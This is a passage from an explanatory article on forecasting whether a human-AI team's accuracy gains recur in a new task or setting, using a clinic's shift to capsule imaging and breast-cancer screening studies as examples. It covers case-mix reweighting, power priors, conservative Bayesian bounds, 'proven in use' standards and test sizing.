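| Explanations and feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The figures suggest that explanations do harm when people can't find out whether to believe them, and may help when they can. But the intervals with feedback are wide, and only 24 results combined feedback with explanations. None of the studies compared similar people with and without feedback, so other differences between studies could be responsible. Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies with data on individual trials, in which people learned to follow a better AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

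The clinic can find out before it starts how soon doctors will learn the correct diagnosis, and for which cases. The change to capsule images may be unfavourable in this respect. A capsule camera can't take a tissue sample, as a doctor can during a colonoscopy, so confirming a lesion often requires another procedure. Doctors who learn the correct diagnosis late, and only for some cases, may not develop the judgement that they built up on colitis.

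Joint gains are also more likely to recur if the doctor can check an answer before accepting it. If she can prove that the AI is wrong, she has the certainty that Peng and colleagues' theorem requires and can safely overrule the AI. Jack, the student who checked his language model against a textbook, could get such proof for some exercises. Checking doesn't require long experience with the AI, so a gain that depends on it should recur on a new task if the new answers are equally easy to check.

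A doctor reviewing capsule images is better placed to remove the AI's false alarms than to find the lesions it missed, though the misses may be the more serious errors. When the AI marks an image, she can look at it and may see at once that the "lesion" is an air bubble. But a capsule takes tens of thousands of pictures, and she can't look closely at all those the AI left unmarked.

The arguments for time, training and incentives are plausible, but there is less evidence for them. The 2024 meta-analysis did not examine whether any of the three influences gains.

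Time affects how much the doctor contributes. Suppose she and the AI are each right 80% of the time with independent noise, and a heavier workload lowers her accuracy to 70%. The ideal joint accuracy falls from 88% to 84%, which more than halves the gain over the AI alone. The clinic can compare the minutes available for a colitis video with those for a capsule recording, but only a trial will show how the difference affects accuracy.

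Training could replace some of the feedback that doctors won't get on the job. The clinic could collect capsule images with known answers and have doctors practise on them with the AI, showing them the correct answer after each one. In the review of 140 health-care studies, the benefits depended on training, on trust that matched the AI's performance, and on how well the AI suited the task and the workflow.

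Incentives can prevent doctors from acting on what they know. Suppose a clinic investigates every lesion missed by a doctor who overruled the AI, but no lesion missed by a doctor who followed it. Its doctors then have a reason to follow the AI even when they correctly believe it is wrong. Meyer and Kuchar's calculations assume that the person and the system gain and lose from the same outcomes. The clinic can check whether this is true of its doctors by reading its own rules.

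### What the clinic can find out before it starts

An unfavourable answer in the middle column below is a reason to doubt that the gain will recur, and may save the clinic the cost of a trial. A favourable answer makes a trial worthwhile but can't replace it, because the gain depends on how doctors and AI settle their disagreements on the new cases.

| Feature | Observable beforehand | Observable only by a local test |
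|---|---|---|
| Different errors | sources of the AI's training labels; disagreement rate on unlabelled images | how often both are wrong |
| Private information | which inputs each member has | whether the doctors use theirs well |
| Confidence that tracks correctness | whether doctors and AI state their confidence; results on the old task, as a hint | whether confidence is higher for right answers on the new task |
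| Stronger member | the AI's published accuracy elsewhere | which member is more accurate on the clinic's cases, and by how much |
| Type of task | decision or creation; whether each member has a separate part | whether each part goes to the member who does it better |
| Feedback | how soon true answers arrive, and for which cases | whether doctors learn from them when to trust the AI |
| Answers that can be checked | which answers a doctor can verify, and how long it takes | how many of the AI's errors she catches |
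| Time, training and incentives | minutes per case; planned practice; rules on blame and reward | their effect on the joint answers |

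## Calculating expected performance on the new task

The clinic can't work out an expected error rate from favourable features alone. The calculation is easiest when the new work has kinds of case the clinic has handled before, in different proportions. Suppose the clinic takes on colitis patients from a second hospital before it turns to capsule images, and more of that hospital's videos are hard to grade.

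### Reweighting by case mix

The clinic splits its past videos into easy and hard ones and works out the pair's accuracy on each kind. It then averages the two figures, using the second hospital's case mix as the weights:

expected accuracy = sum over kinds of (share of the kind in the new task × accuracy on that kind)

It does the same for the doctors alone and the AI alone, which also gives it an expected gain. The figures here are invented.

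| | Doctor | AI | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy videos | 90% | 95% | 94% |
| Hard videos | 70% | 50% | 68% |
| Clinic's old mix, 80% easy | 86% | 86% | 88.8% |
| Second hospital, 20% easy | 74% | 59% | 73.2% |

On the old mix, the pair gains 2.8 percentage points. At the second hospital, it does slightly worse than the doctors alone, even though accuracy on each kind of video is unchanged.

The pair did not beat the better member on either kind of video. It was one point behind the AI on easy videos and two points behind the doctors on hard ones. The old gain came from the mix of easy and hard videos, because the pair stayed close to the better member on each kind, and neither member was better on both. With these figures, the pair beats both members overall only if easy videos make up between about 33% and 95% of the total. The gain is largest at exactly 80%, which was the share when the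 clinic measured its pair.

If staff can tell easy videos from hard ones in advance, the AI could grade the easy ones alone and the doctors the hard ones alone. Based on the same table, accuracy would be 90% on the old mix and 75% at the second hospital, higher than the pair's in both cases.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. If the record contains 800 easy and 200 hard videos, the 95% margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points for the old mix. It rises to about 5.2 points for the second hospital, because the 200 hard videos get four fifths of the weight. The 1,000 old cases then give an estimate only as precise as one from about 280 cases at the second hospital.

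Cases can also be grouped by their true answer. Suppose a human-AI pair correctly classifies 85% of images with a lesion and 95% of images without one. If half the images show a lesion, the pair is right 90% of the time, and about 6% of its alarms are false. If only 5% show a lesion, more than half of its alarms are false. A clinic that compared only overall accuracy would think the process had improved, because accuracy rises to 94.5%.

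This calculation assumes that accuracy within each kind of video stays the same in the new setting. Accuracy can change if a kind includes both easier and harder videos, and their proportions differ in the new setting. Suppose half of the clinic's hard videos are blurred and half show unusual disease, and the pair gets 80% of the blurred ones right and 56% of the others. If three quarters of the second hospital's hard videos show unusual disease, accuracy on hard videos falls from 68% to 62%, and overall accuracy from 73.2% to 68.4%. Different doctors, a different AI or a different protocol would also break the assumption. The new mix itself could too, since doctors who see mostly hard videos may tire or learn to distrust the AI. The clinic can check the assumption by having the pair grade a few dozen labelled videos of each kind from the second hospital.

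### Opening the box

Reweighting treats the pair as a sealed box with one error rate for each kind of case. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, open the box by also asking whether the machine failed. Their "clear-box" model describes breast cancer screening, in which a computer tool marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. It covers only missed cancers. For each kind of cancer:

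miss rate = P(tool works) × P(reader misses, given that the tool works) + P(tool fails) × P(reader misses, given that the tool fails)

The tool "works" if it marks the features that point to the cancer. Strigini and colleagues chose illustrative numbers of realistic size for a trial and for ordinary screening.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the trial | 80% | 20% |
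| Share in ordinary screening | 90% | 10% |
| Tool fails | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses when the tool works | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses when the tool fails | 18% | 90% |
| Missed overall | 14.3% | 60.5% |

Reweighting gives a miss rate of 23.5% in the trial and 18.9% in ordinary screening. The extra detail helps predict what happens when the tool changes. If its developers made it fail a tenth as often on easy cancers, the miss rate in screening would fall only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because readers do almost as well on those cancers when the tool fails. The same improvement on difficult cancers would lower the miss rate to 17.1%. Even with a tool that never failed, it would be 16.6%, because readers still miss some cancers that the tool has marked.

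Strigini and colleagues first considered a simpler model, in which the reader examines a feature if either the reader or the tool notices it, and then classifies it. This would let an analyst combine the results of separate tests of the reader and the tool. But the model requires readers to behave the same with the tool as without it, and nobody can observe where noticing ends and classifying begins. For the same reasons, the clinic can't work out the pair's error rate from separate tests of its doctors and its AI, and needs a record of the doctors working with the AI.

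A full log provides the numbers for the model. In the colorectal study with 21 endoscopists, the final answer was wrong in 5.5% of readings when the tool was right and in 58.2% when the tool was wrong. If an upgrade removed half of the tool's errors and those two rates stayed the same, the pair's error rate would fall from 19.8% to 12.6%.

That forecast is somewhat too optimistic. Strigini and colleagues warn that a large difference between the two rates may partly reflect cases that are hard for everyone, and the colorectal counts show this. The endoscopists' unaided answers were wrong in 48% of the readings where the tool was wrong, but in only 14% of those where it was right. If the clinic also separates readings by whether the doctor was right at first, and assumes the upgrade removes a random half of the tool's errors, the forecast becomes 13.6%.

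The model cannot correct for the high proportion of cancers in many trials. Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, but a trial with so few cancers would take far too long, so the trial that Strigini and colleagues had in mind used a much higher proportion. They suspected that this changes how readers behave. A reader who expects a cancer in every few films may search harder, or recall patients more readily, than one who expects a cancer in every few hundred. The formula covers only patients with cancer, so it doesn't include the share of patients who have it. Any effect of that share would change the reader's miss rates, and someone would have to measure it in similar work.

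### How much an old case is worth

The clinic can't reweight its colitis videos to match the capsule images, because the two tasks have no kinds of case in common. It might still consider the colitis record relevant, because the doctors are the same and the AI is similar. If so, it could count each old case as a fraction of a new one. Statisticians call the result a power prior.

Suppose the pair was right in 900 of 1,000 colitis cases and in 40 of 50 capsule cases from a local test. A uniform prior treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely before any data arrive, which has the same effect as adding one right and one wrong answer. If each old case has weight w:

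estimated accuracy = (1 + 40 + 900w) / (2 + 50 + 1,000w)

| Weight of an old case | Estimated accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 88% to 91% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 80% to 91% |
| 0 | 79% | 67% to 89% |

The choice of weight moves the estimate by ten points. If the clinic requires 85%, the process passes with any weight above about 0.064. Whoever sets the weight should therefore have no stake in the launch, and should choose it before the local test and explain the choice in writing. In a hospital, a safety committee might set the weight, and the regulator should be able to dispute it. The clinic should also publish the estimate for several weights to show how much it depends on the committee's judgement.

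A weight of 0.1 is hard to argue about, because few people have any sense of what it means. It is easier to ask how far the pair's accuracy typically differs between two tasks of this sort. If d is the standard deviation of that difference, p the old accuracy and n the number of old cases, the old record is worth roughly this many new cases:

p(1 − p) / (p(1 − p)/n + d²)

| Typical difference between tasks (d) | What 1,000 old cases are worth | Estimated accuracy |
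|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1,000 | 89% |
| 1 point | 474 | 89% |
| 3 points | 91 | 86% |
| 5 points | 35 | 83% |
| 10 points | 9 | 80% |

A weight of 0.1 therefore assumes that accuracy usually differs by about three points between tasks. In the evaluation of 274 medical professionals, people and AI together were right in 84%, 80% and 78% of readings on the three endoscopy tasks, so the typical difference between two tasks was about four points. With that difference, 1,000 old cases would count as about 50 new ones. This estimate is rough because it rests on only three tasks, and the clinic should probably assume a larger difference.

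More colitis cases would hardly improve the estimate, because the uncertainty comes from the move between tasks. With a typical difference of five points between tasks, even a million colitis cases would help the clinic only about as much as labeling 36 more capsule images.

The local test can show that a weight is too high. A pair that was still right 90% of the time would have only about a 2.5% chance of making ten or more errors in 50 cases, so 40 out of 50 is evidence against counting the colitis cases in full. Agreement between the two results would be less informative, because a pair that was right on only 85% of capsule images would still have about a 22% chance of getting at least 45 of 50 right.

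### The average setting and the next one

If a process already has records from several places, the clinic might average them. Suppose ten hospitals have used the same protocol and software, each with a very long record. Their accuracies average 87%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The usual 95% confidence interval for the average is 87% ± 2.9 points. The clinic isn't the average hospital, though. It needs a prediction interval, which is meant to contain the result of a single new hospital:

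average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Here s is the standard deviation between hospitals, k is the number of hospitals, and t is a multiplier that equals 2.26 for ten hospitals. The prediction interval is 87% ± 9.5 points, or about 78% to 96%. The confidence interval uses √(1/k) instead of √(1 + 1/k) because it accounts only for error in estimating the average. The added 1 accounts for how much the next hospital may differ from that average. With 100 hospitals, the confidence interval would shrink to ±0.8 points, but the prediction interval would still be ±8 points.

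The same distinction applies to gains. The 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments gave a confidence interval for the average gain or loss, but the experiments' results varied so much that a prediction interval for one new experiment would be far wider. A prediction interval also assumes that the new hospital resembles the others as much as they resemble each other, so data from ten hospitals that all grade colitis can't be used to calculate one for capsule images.

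### Conservative Bayesian inference

The discount and the prediction interval both require someone to describe their uncertainty in full, which few people can do reliably. In conservative Bayesian inference, an expert only has to state one or two beliefs that the evidence supports, and the analyst then looks for the worst outcome compatible with those beliefs.

The method grew out of safety engineering. When Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the software in its main protection system would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A review of the whole plant found that once in 1,000 would be enough. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues describe the informal reasoning they encountered. Because people were fairly confident of the stronger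 figure, they treated the weaker one as certain and claimed only that.

To test this reasoning, Bishop and colleagues take an expert who is confident to degree 1 − x that the failure rate is below y, and who will say nothing more. In the worst case, the rate is exactly y if the expert is right, and the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then:

y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

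The expert's doubt about the failure rate matters as much as the rate itself. To treat 1 in 1,000 as a safe estimate of the failure rate, an expert would need to be 99.91% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000.

A few successful uses greatly reduce this pessimism, because a system that nearly always fails would soon have failed. With 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.0005, the worst-case chance of failure is 0.010495 before any test and 0.000573 after 50 demands without a failure. The method also works at the scale of a clinic. If its doctors are 90% confident that the pair errs on fewer than 10% of capsule images, the worst-case chance of an error is 19% before any local cases and 10.2% after 20 local cases without an error.

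More error-free cases will never bring the bound below 10%, since the doctors said nothing about how far below 10% the rate might be. Bishop and colleagues show that the bound can keep falling if the expert also assigns some probability to the system having no faults. That could be sensible for very simple software, but not for a doctor and an AI reading images.

### Evidence from one situation used in another

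*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extends the method to using evidence from an old situation, A, in a new one, B. This requires a stated degree of confidence, φ, that B is no worse than A. The paper suggests basing φ on how often similar changes have turned out badly.

In Salako and colleagues' main example, a company has tested an autonomous vehicle in city A and wants to use it in city B. It needs 95% confidence that the vehicle will cause at most one fatal accident in 100 million miles, about the rate of human drivers in the United States. For each city, the company is already 90% confident that the vehicle meets a goal a hundred times stricter. If it ignores city A, it must drive 75.5 million miles in city B without a fatality. If it is also 95% confident that the vehicle is at least as safe in B as in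 A, their formula gives the following requirements.

| Miles in city A without a fatality | Miles then needed in city B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81 million |
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

The old evidence can reduce the new testing required by more than three quarters. But the requirement rises slightly after the first mile, and it rises again if city A's record becomes extremely long. After 10 billion perfect miles there, the company would need more new testing than if it had ignored that record.

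*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) traces both effects to the worst-case beliefs that the company's statements leave open. Before any driving, the company's doubt may include the possibility that the vehicle always fails in city A but is excellent in city B. One safe mile in A rules this out, and the confidence that rested on it disappears. The statements also leave open the possibility that the vehicle is almost perfect in A but not quite good enough in B, and each further safe mile in A makes that possibility more likely.

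Both effects disappear under the stronger assumption that B is no worse than A with probability φ, whatever A's true failure rate is. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call this "unconditional improvement". It could be reasonable if B is A with an extra safety monitor, since B should then fail only where A fails. It would be harder to defend if different teams designed the two systems. Under this assumption, good results from A always increase confidence in B, but they can't raise it above φ until B itself is tested.

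The same limit applies to the clinic. If its doctors are only 70% confident that the pair does at least as well on capsule images as on colitis, then under this worst-case reasoning no colitis record, however long and error-free, can justify more than 70% confidence in its reliability on capsule images. The doctors need separate evidence for the link between the tasks, because the colitis record doesn't contain any. The formulas also assume that no failures occurred in either situation, so they suit rare disasters better than the clinic's ordinary errors.

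A difference in case mix can sometimes link past performance to the new task. Salako and colleagues point out that if the old situation had more of the kinds of case that cause failures, and the failure rate within each kind stays the same, the overall failure rate can't be higher in the new situation. A clinic that moves to a hospital with fewer hard colitis videos could use this argument to show that the pair will be at least as accurate there, but not that it will keep its gain over the AI alone. In the worked example, if 97% of the videos were easy, the pair's accuracy would rise from 88.8% to 93.2%, but the AI alone would reach 93.7%.

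Salako and colleagues found that similar-sounding statements about B and A can lead to very different requirements. They call it "unethical and dangerous" to pick the statement that gives the most favourable result. A safety committee that sets a discount after seeing the local test would be doing much the same.

### "Proven in use"

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, lets a company rely on a component's history under the heading "proven in use". Salako and colleagues interpret this rule as requiring the history to come from an identical system under identical conditions. They object that history from a slightly different system or slightly different conditions is still relevant evidence, though less relevant.

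Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* reproduces the IEC's own explanation from 2005, which is less strict. Past conditions must be "the same as, or sufficiently close to" the new ones. If they differ in any way, the company must show by analysis and testing that hidden design faults are unlikely enough. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls for evidence that the application is "clearly comparable", recorded hours of use, a history of software versions, and a formal system that separates dangerous failures from safe ones. The clinic's log already contains equivalents of most of these.

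The standard also limits what an old record can support. It has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. The IEC's specification for reused software, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), allows proven-in-use claims only at SIL 1 and SIL 2. Ladkin and Littlewood's *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015) called the standard's annex on statistical evaluation sparse and sometimes misleading. A new edition with a revised annex is in development, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-7 ED3*.

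The clinic would need a local test under either reading. The strict reading would rule out the colitis record as evidence about capsule images, and the looser one would require the clinic to analyse every difference and test the process. A human-AI process is also harder to reproduce than the standard's components. A company can buy the same sensor twice, but the doctors who produced the colitis record have since gained experience, and some may have left.

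### The size of the local test

The number of cases a local test needs depends on the error rate the clinic wants to rule out and how far the true rate is below it. If the test must contain no errors, the 3/n bound gives the approximate number of cases, and 29 cases without an error are just enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%. Bishop and colleagues give an example from nuclear safety, where showing with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 4,602 demands without a failure.

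A test that allows no errors is a poor choice for work in which errors are normal. A pair with a true error rate of 5% would pass the 29-case test only about 23% of the time. A larger test can allow a few errors. Suppose the clinic will accept the process only if the test shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 15%. The table gives the number of cases the clinic needs to give a good enough process an 80% chance of passing.

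| True error rate | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 60 |
| 10% | about 280 |
| 12% | about 820 |

In the 60-case test, the process passes if it makes no more than four errors. The clinic has to fix the number of cases and the error limit in advance, because if it kept adding cases until the result looked good, it would accept too many poor processes.

These figures concern only whether the pair is good enough. The clinic would usually need many more cases to show that the pair does better than either the human or the AI alone, because the gain is often only a few points. A small clinic might reasonably test the error rate first and test for the gain once it has more data.

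The rarest important kind of case often determines the size of the test. If 5% of capsule images show a lesion and the clinic wants 60 lesions to count misses, a random sample would need about 1,200 images. The clinic could instead use a set in which half the images show a lesion and reweight the results, but doctors may read such a set differently, as Strigini and colleagues describe. A compromise is to slip images with known lesions into the doctors' ordinary work, a few at a time, so that lesions stay almost as rare as usual. The doctors would have to agree to this beforehand, and staff would have to make sure that no test image reached a real patient's file.

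The test also has to give the pair the same time per case, protocol and information that it will have in ordinary work. Otherwise the test measures a different process, and adding more cases doesn't correct for that.

### Kinds of case with no record

Every method so far needs an error rate for each kind of case, or a reason to think that one kind resembles another. If a kind has never occurred before, the clinic can only set limits on the overall error rate. Suppose the pair errs on 10% of familiar cases, and 10% of the new cases are unfamiliar. The overall error rate is then between 9%, if the pair gets all the unfamiliar cases right, and 19%, if it gets them all wrong. When all the new cases are unfamiliar, as the capsule images are, the limits are 0% and 100%.

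*Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) gives an invented example of how badly a long record can mislead. A temperature sensor has run for over half a million hours without a failure. If future use were like past use, that record would justify more than 99% confidence that the sensor fails less than once in 100,000 hours. Its maker then replaces some chips and sells it to a plant where extreme heat occurs daily. In earlier plants, extreme heat had always led to a shutdown, which restarted the software. In the new plant the software keeps running, the new chips report several faults at once, and the space for recording them overflows, so the sensor fails about once every two weeks.

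An assessor had judged the two uses "sufficiently similar" because the heat was within the sensor's specification. The old record contained no long run of simultaneous faults, so discounting it by any amount could not have revealed the problem. Ladkin notes that statisticians would have required the same distribution of inputs in both uses and a perfect way of detecting failures.

The clinic can at least estimate how often unfamiliar cases will turn up. Alan Turing and I. J. Good showed that the chance of the next case being a new kind is roughly the share of past cases whose kind has occurred exactly once. If 6 of 200 local capsule recordings show a finding that appears in no other recording, about 3% of future recordings will contain a new finding. The estimate holds only while recordings keep coming from the same source, and it does not predict how the pair will handle unfamiliar cases.

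The clinic can't calculate an error rate for those cases until it has some with known answers. It can ask other hospitals for labelled recordings of rare findings and have its doctors read them with the AI. If there are none, it can leave such cases out of the intended use and send them to a specialist who has read such recordings before, provided someone can recognise them in time.

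## How well earlier results have predicted later ones

The weight the clinic gives its colitis record depends on how much results usually change from one task or setting to another. Others facing the same question have gone ahead with the new task or setting, and researchers have sometimes measured what happened. Breast screening has the longest history of this kind. Since the late 1990s, radiologists in several countries have read mammograms (breast X-rays) with the help of two generations of software.

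Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the radiologists recall for more tests, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they don't recall. Most of the studies don't include results for the software alone, so they can show whether an improvement over unaided radiologists recurred, but not whether complementarity did.

### From early trials to routine screening

The first generation of software, called computer-aided detection, is the kind of marking tool the clear-box model describes. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first such tool in 1998, after promising tests on selected mammograms.

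Some early forecasts of how much computer-aided detection would help radiologists came from old mammograms. In *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection*, Brem, Baum and colleagues (2003) studied 500 cancers, of which radiologists had found 377. They estimated that the software would have led the radiologists to 80 of the other 123, raising sensitivity from 75.4% to 91.4%, a relative increase of about a fifth. *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate* (2004), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reported that the software had marked 71% of missed cancers.

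In 2001, Freer and Ulissey published a trial of the software on women as they came in for screening. A radiologist read each mammogram unaided, then looked again at the areas the software had marked. According to the trade publication CancerNetwork, the trial covered 12,860 women and found 49 cancers. The radiologist and the software both recognised 32 of them, the radiologist alone found 9, and 8 were found only because of the software. The software thus raised the count from 41 to 49, or by 19.5%, while the share of women recalled rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. With only eight extra cancers, the 95% interval for the increase runs from about 8% to 42%. *Screening mammograms* (2006) reported a later trial of the same kind, in which the software added 8 cancers to the 105 that radiologists had found.

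By 2008, radiologists were using computer-aided detection for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Researchers could then compare the forecasts with results in ordinary practice.

| Evidence | Change in cancers found | Women recalled, without and with software |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from old images, 2003 | +21% | not estimated |
| Trial with 12,860 women, 2001 | +19.5% | 6.5%, 7.7% |
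| Trial with 21,349 mammograms, 2006 | +7.6% | rose to 10.8% |
| Seven US facilities before and after adoption, 1998–2002 | +1% | 10.1%, 13.2% |
| 66 US facilities, 2003–2009 | −1% | 9.1%, 8.7% |

At the seven facilities, radiologists found only about 130 cancers with the software, so the 95% interval for the change in cancer detection runs from roughly −17% to +24%, which does not rule out an increase of a fifth. The rise in biopsies, about 20%, was clearer. The comparison at 66 facilities covers 625,625 examinations, and the upper end of its interval is about +15%. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software, to allow for learning, made no difference. In a further analysis of 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, summarised in NEJM Clinician, sensitivity did not change after adoption and specificity fell slightly, from 91.9% to 91.4%.

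Sensitivity can understate the benefit of such software, because researchers usually learn of a missed cancer only if it surfaces within a year or so. Suppose 104 women have cancer. Unaided radiologists find 80 of the cancers, 20 more surface within the year, and 4 stay hidden. The recorded sensitivity is 80/100, or 80%. If the software helps radiologists find 4 of the 20 and all 4 hidden ones, the recorded sensitivity rises to 88/104, or 85%. The recorded gain is about 5 percentage points, but the true gain across all 104 cancers is nearly 8. This effect can't explain the US results, though, because the number of cancers found per 1,000 women did not rise either.

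A better explanation is that the early work had almost no way to record harm. In Freer and Ulissey's trial, the radiologist had already read the mammogram before the marks appeared, so a second look could add a detected cancer but would hardly ever remove one. As a test for harm, this comes close to the "no lose" investigation that philosophers warn about. In ordinary use, a radiologist who knows that marks are coming may search less carefully before they appear. At the US facilities, 107 radiologists read some mammograms with the software and some without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the finding that detection did not rise, because the radiologists may have used the software for harder mammograms and they read only about 12% of their mammograms without it.

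The forecast from old images also left out women without cancer. Even on an optimistic estimate, the software would help radiologists find one extra cancer per 1,000 women screened, and they would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it. After dismissing that many, a radiologist may well dismiss the mark that shows the extra cancer too.

### The same software with different readers

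Software can help some readers and hinder others without this showing in the average. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) re-analysed a British experiment that tested a version of the product the seven US facilities used. Fifty readers, 30 of them radiologists, each judged 180 cases, including 60 cancers, once with the software and once without. The original researchers had found no significant average effect and no sign that able and less able readers responded differently.

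Povyakalo and colleagues, who include the developers of the clear-box model, scored each reader's unaided performance as the share of women with cancer she recalled minus the share of healthy women she recalled. They scored each cancer by the share of readers who missed it without the software. They then estimated how the software changed each reader's chance of recalling the woman with each cancer, and used the pattern in these estimates to divide the readers and the cancers into groups.

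| Readers | Cancers | Change in sensitivity with the software | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating | 45 easier | +1.6 points | +0.3 to +2.8 |
| 6 most discriminating | 15 harder | −14.5 points | −25.7 to −3.4 |

The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones. A strong reader who was reassured by the absence of a mark could have missed a cancer she would otherwise have caught. A weaker reader would probably have missed the harder cancers anyway, so false reassurance was less likely to change her decisions on them.

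The loss among the strongest readers is less certain than its interval suggests. It rests on about 90 decisions, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose where to divide the groups after seeing the pattern. The six strongest readers recalled 40% of the harder cancers unaided and about 26% with the software, while the others recalled 29% unaided. Those same unaided decisions partly determined which readers were among the six, so part of the fall could be due to good luck in the unaided readings that didn't recur with the software. Povyakalo and colleagues think this unlikely because a reader's rating was not significantly correlated with her unaided sensitivity (p = 0.08), but with only 50 readers, this is weak evidence. Two earlier studies by the same group better support the loss. They used a set of cases with many cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly, and radiologists were significantly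 less sensitive with the software than without it.

If the pattern is real, two hospitals could buy the same software and get opposite results because their radiologists differ in skill. A doctor's skill also depends on the task. The clinic's best colitis readers may be average or worse on capsule images of the small bowel, so a record of which doctors gained on colitis may not predict which will gain on the small bowel.

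### A newer AI and a different protocol

The next generation of software has done better in a large Swedish trial than one might have expected from the US failure alone. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, machine-learning software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

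The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that surface before the next round or within two years of the last one. This rate is a good measure of whether the process missed cancers that mattered, because extra detections alone do not improve it. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial allowed the AI-supported rate to be up to 20% higher, so the new process passed, but the trial did not show that it prevents interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

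*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) compares the trial's three analyses. After the first 80,033 women, radiologists with AI had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and those without it had found 5.1, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among all the women, the rates were 6.4 with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29% (95% interval 9% to 51%). The AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. In this case the early result predicted the final one well, as expected when the women, software, protocol and radiologists all come from the same trial.

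It is hard to say which difference between MASAI and the US practice produced the better result. The software was new, but so was the protocol, and the Swedish comparison group had two radiologists for every mammogram. An English trial with the older software partly answers the question. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports that one reader with the software found 198 of 227 cancers, with a recall rate of 3.9%, while two readers without it found 199, with a recall rate of 3.4%. The older software could therefore stand in for a second reader, with some extra recalls, during the same years that it failed to improve US screening, so its usefulness depended on what it replaced. MASAI had a stronger result than the English trial, since its radiologists found more cancers than the standard pairs did.

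Sensitivity figures from different countries can mislead in this comparison because the follow-up periods differ. The US researchers counted cancers that surfaced within one year, while the Swedish researchers in MASAI followed women for about two, which gave more missed cancers time to appear. Sensitivity was about 85% for US radiologists with the old software and 80.5% in MASAI with the new AI, so a forecast based on the raw figures would rank the two tools in the wrong order.

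A study in Germany, called PRAIM, tested a different AI product. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 461,818 women it followed at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use the AI for each examination. The AI tagged clearly unremarkable examinations as "normal". If a radiologist dismissed an examination that the AI had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted her to look again.

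With AI, the radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They also recalled slightly fewer women. The increase is smaller than the 29% in MASAI, but the two intervals overlap so much that chance could explain the difference. As in MASAI, detection rose with AI, even though the country, product and protocol were new.

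The size of the German increase depends heavily on a statistical correction. On the raw counts, radiologists found only about 8% more cancers with AI, and they recalled more women, 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. But the radiologists had chosen when to use the AI, and examinations that it classified as normal were more common in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues therefore weighted the groups to match them on which radiologists read the mammograms and how the AI had classified them. In a check where no effect should appear, they found a difference of 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. This is reassuring, but a bias of several points could still fit within the interval. MASAI needed no such correction because women were assigned to groups at random.

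In PRAIM, more than half of the increase in cancers found with AI came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. Radiologists found 1.4 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without it. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was too small to distinguish from chance. With the old US software, too, radiologists had found more in situ cancers but no more invasive ones, although the total did not rise. MASAI's results were more encouraging, since sensitivity rose for invasive cancers, and 75 women in the AI group had an invasive interval cancer compared with 89 in the other group. A clinic that forecasts only the number of lesions found could therefore get that number right and still misjudge how much patients benefit.

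The German alerts suggest that the newer software got better results partly because its alerts are far easier to take seriously. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 alerts. The older software would have shown them thousands of false marks for each extra cancer. This comparison is rough, because an alert covers a whole examination while a mark covers one spot, and because the second radiologist might have caught some of the 204 cancers anyway.

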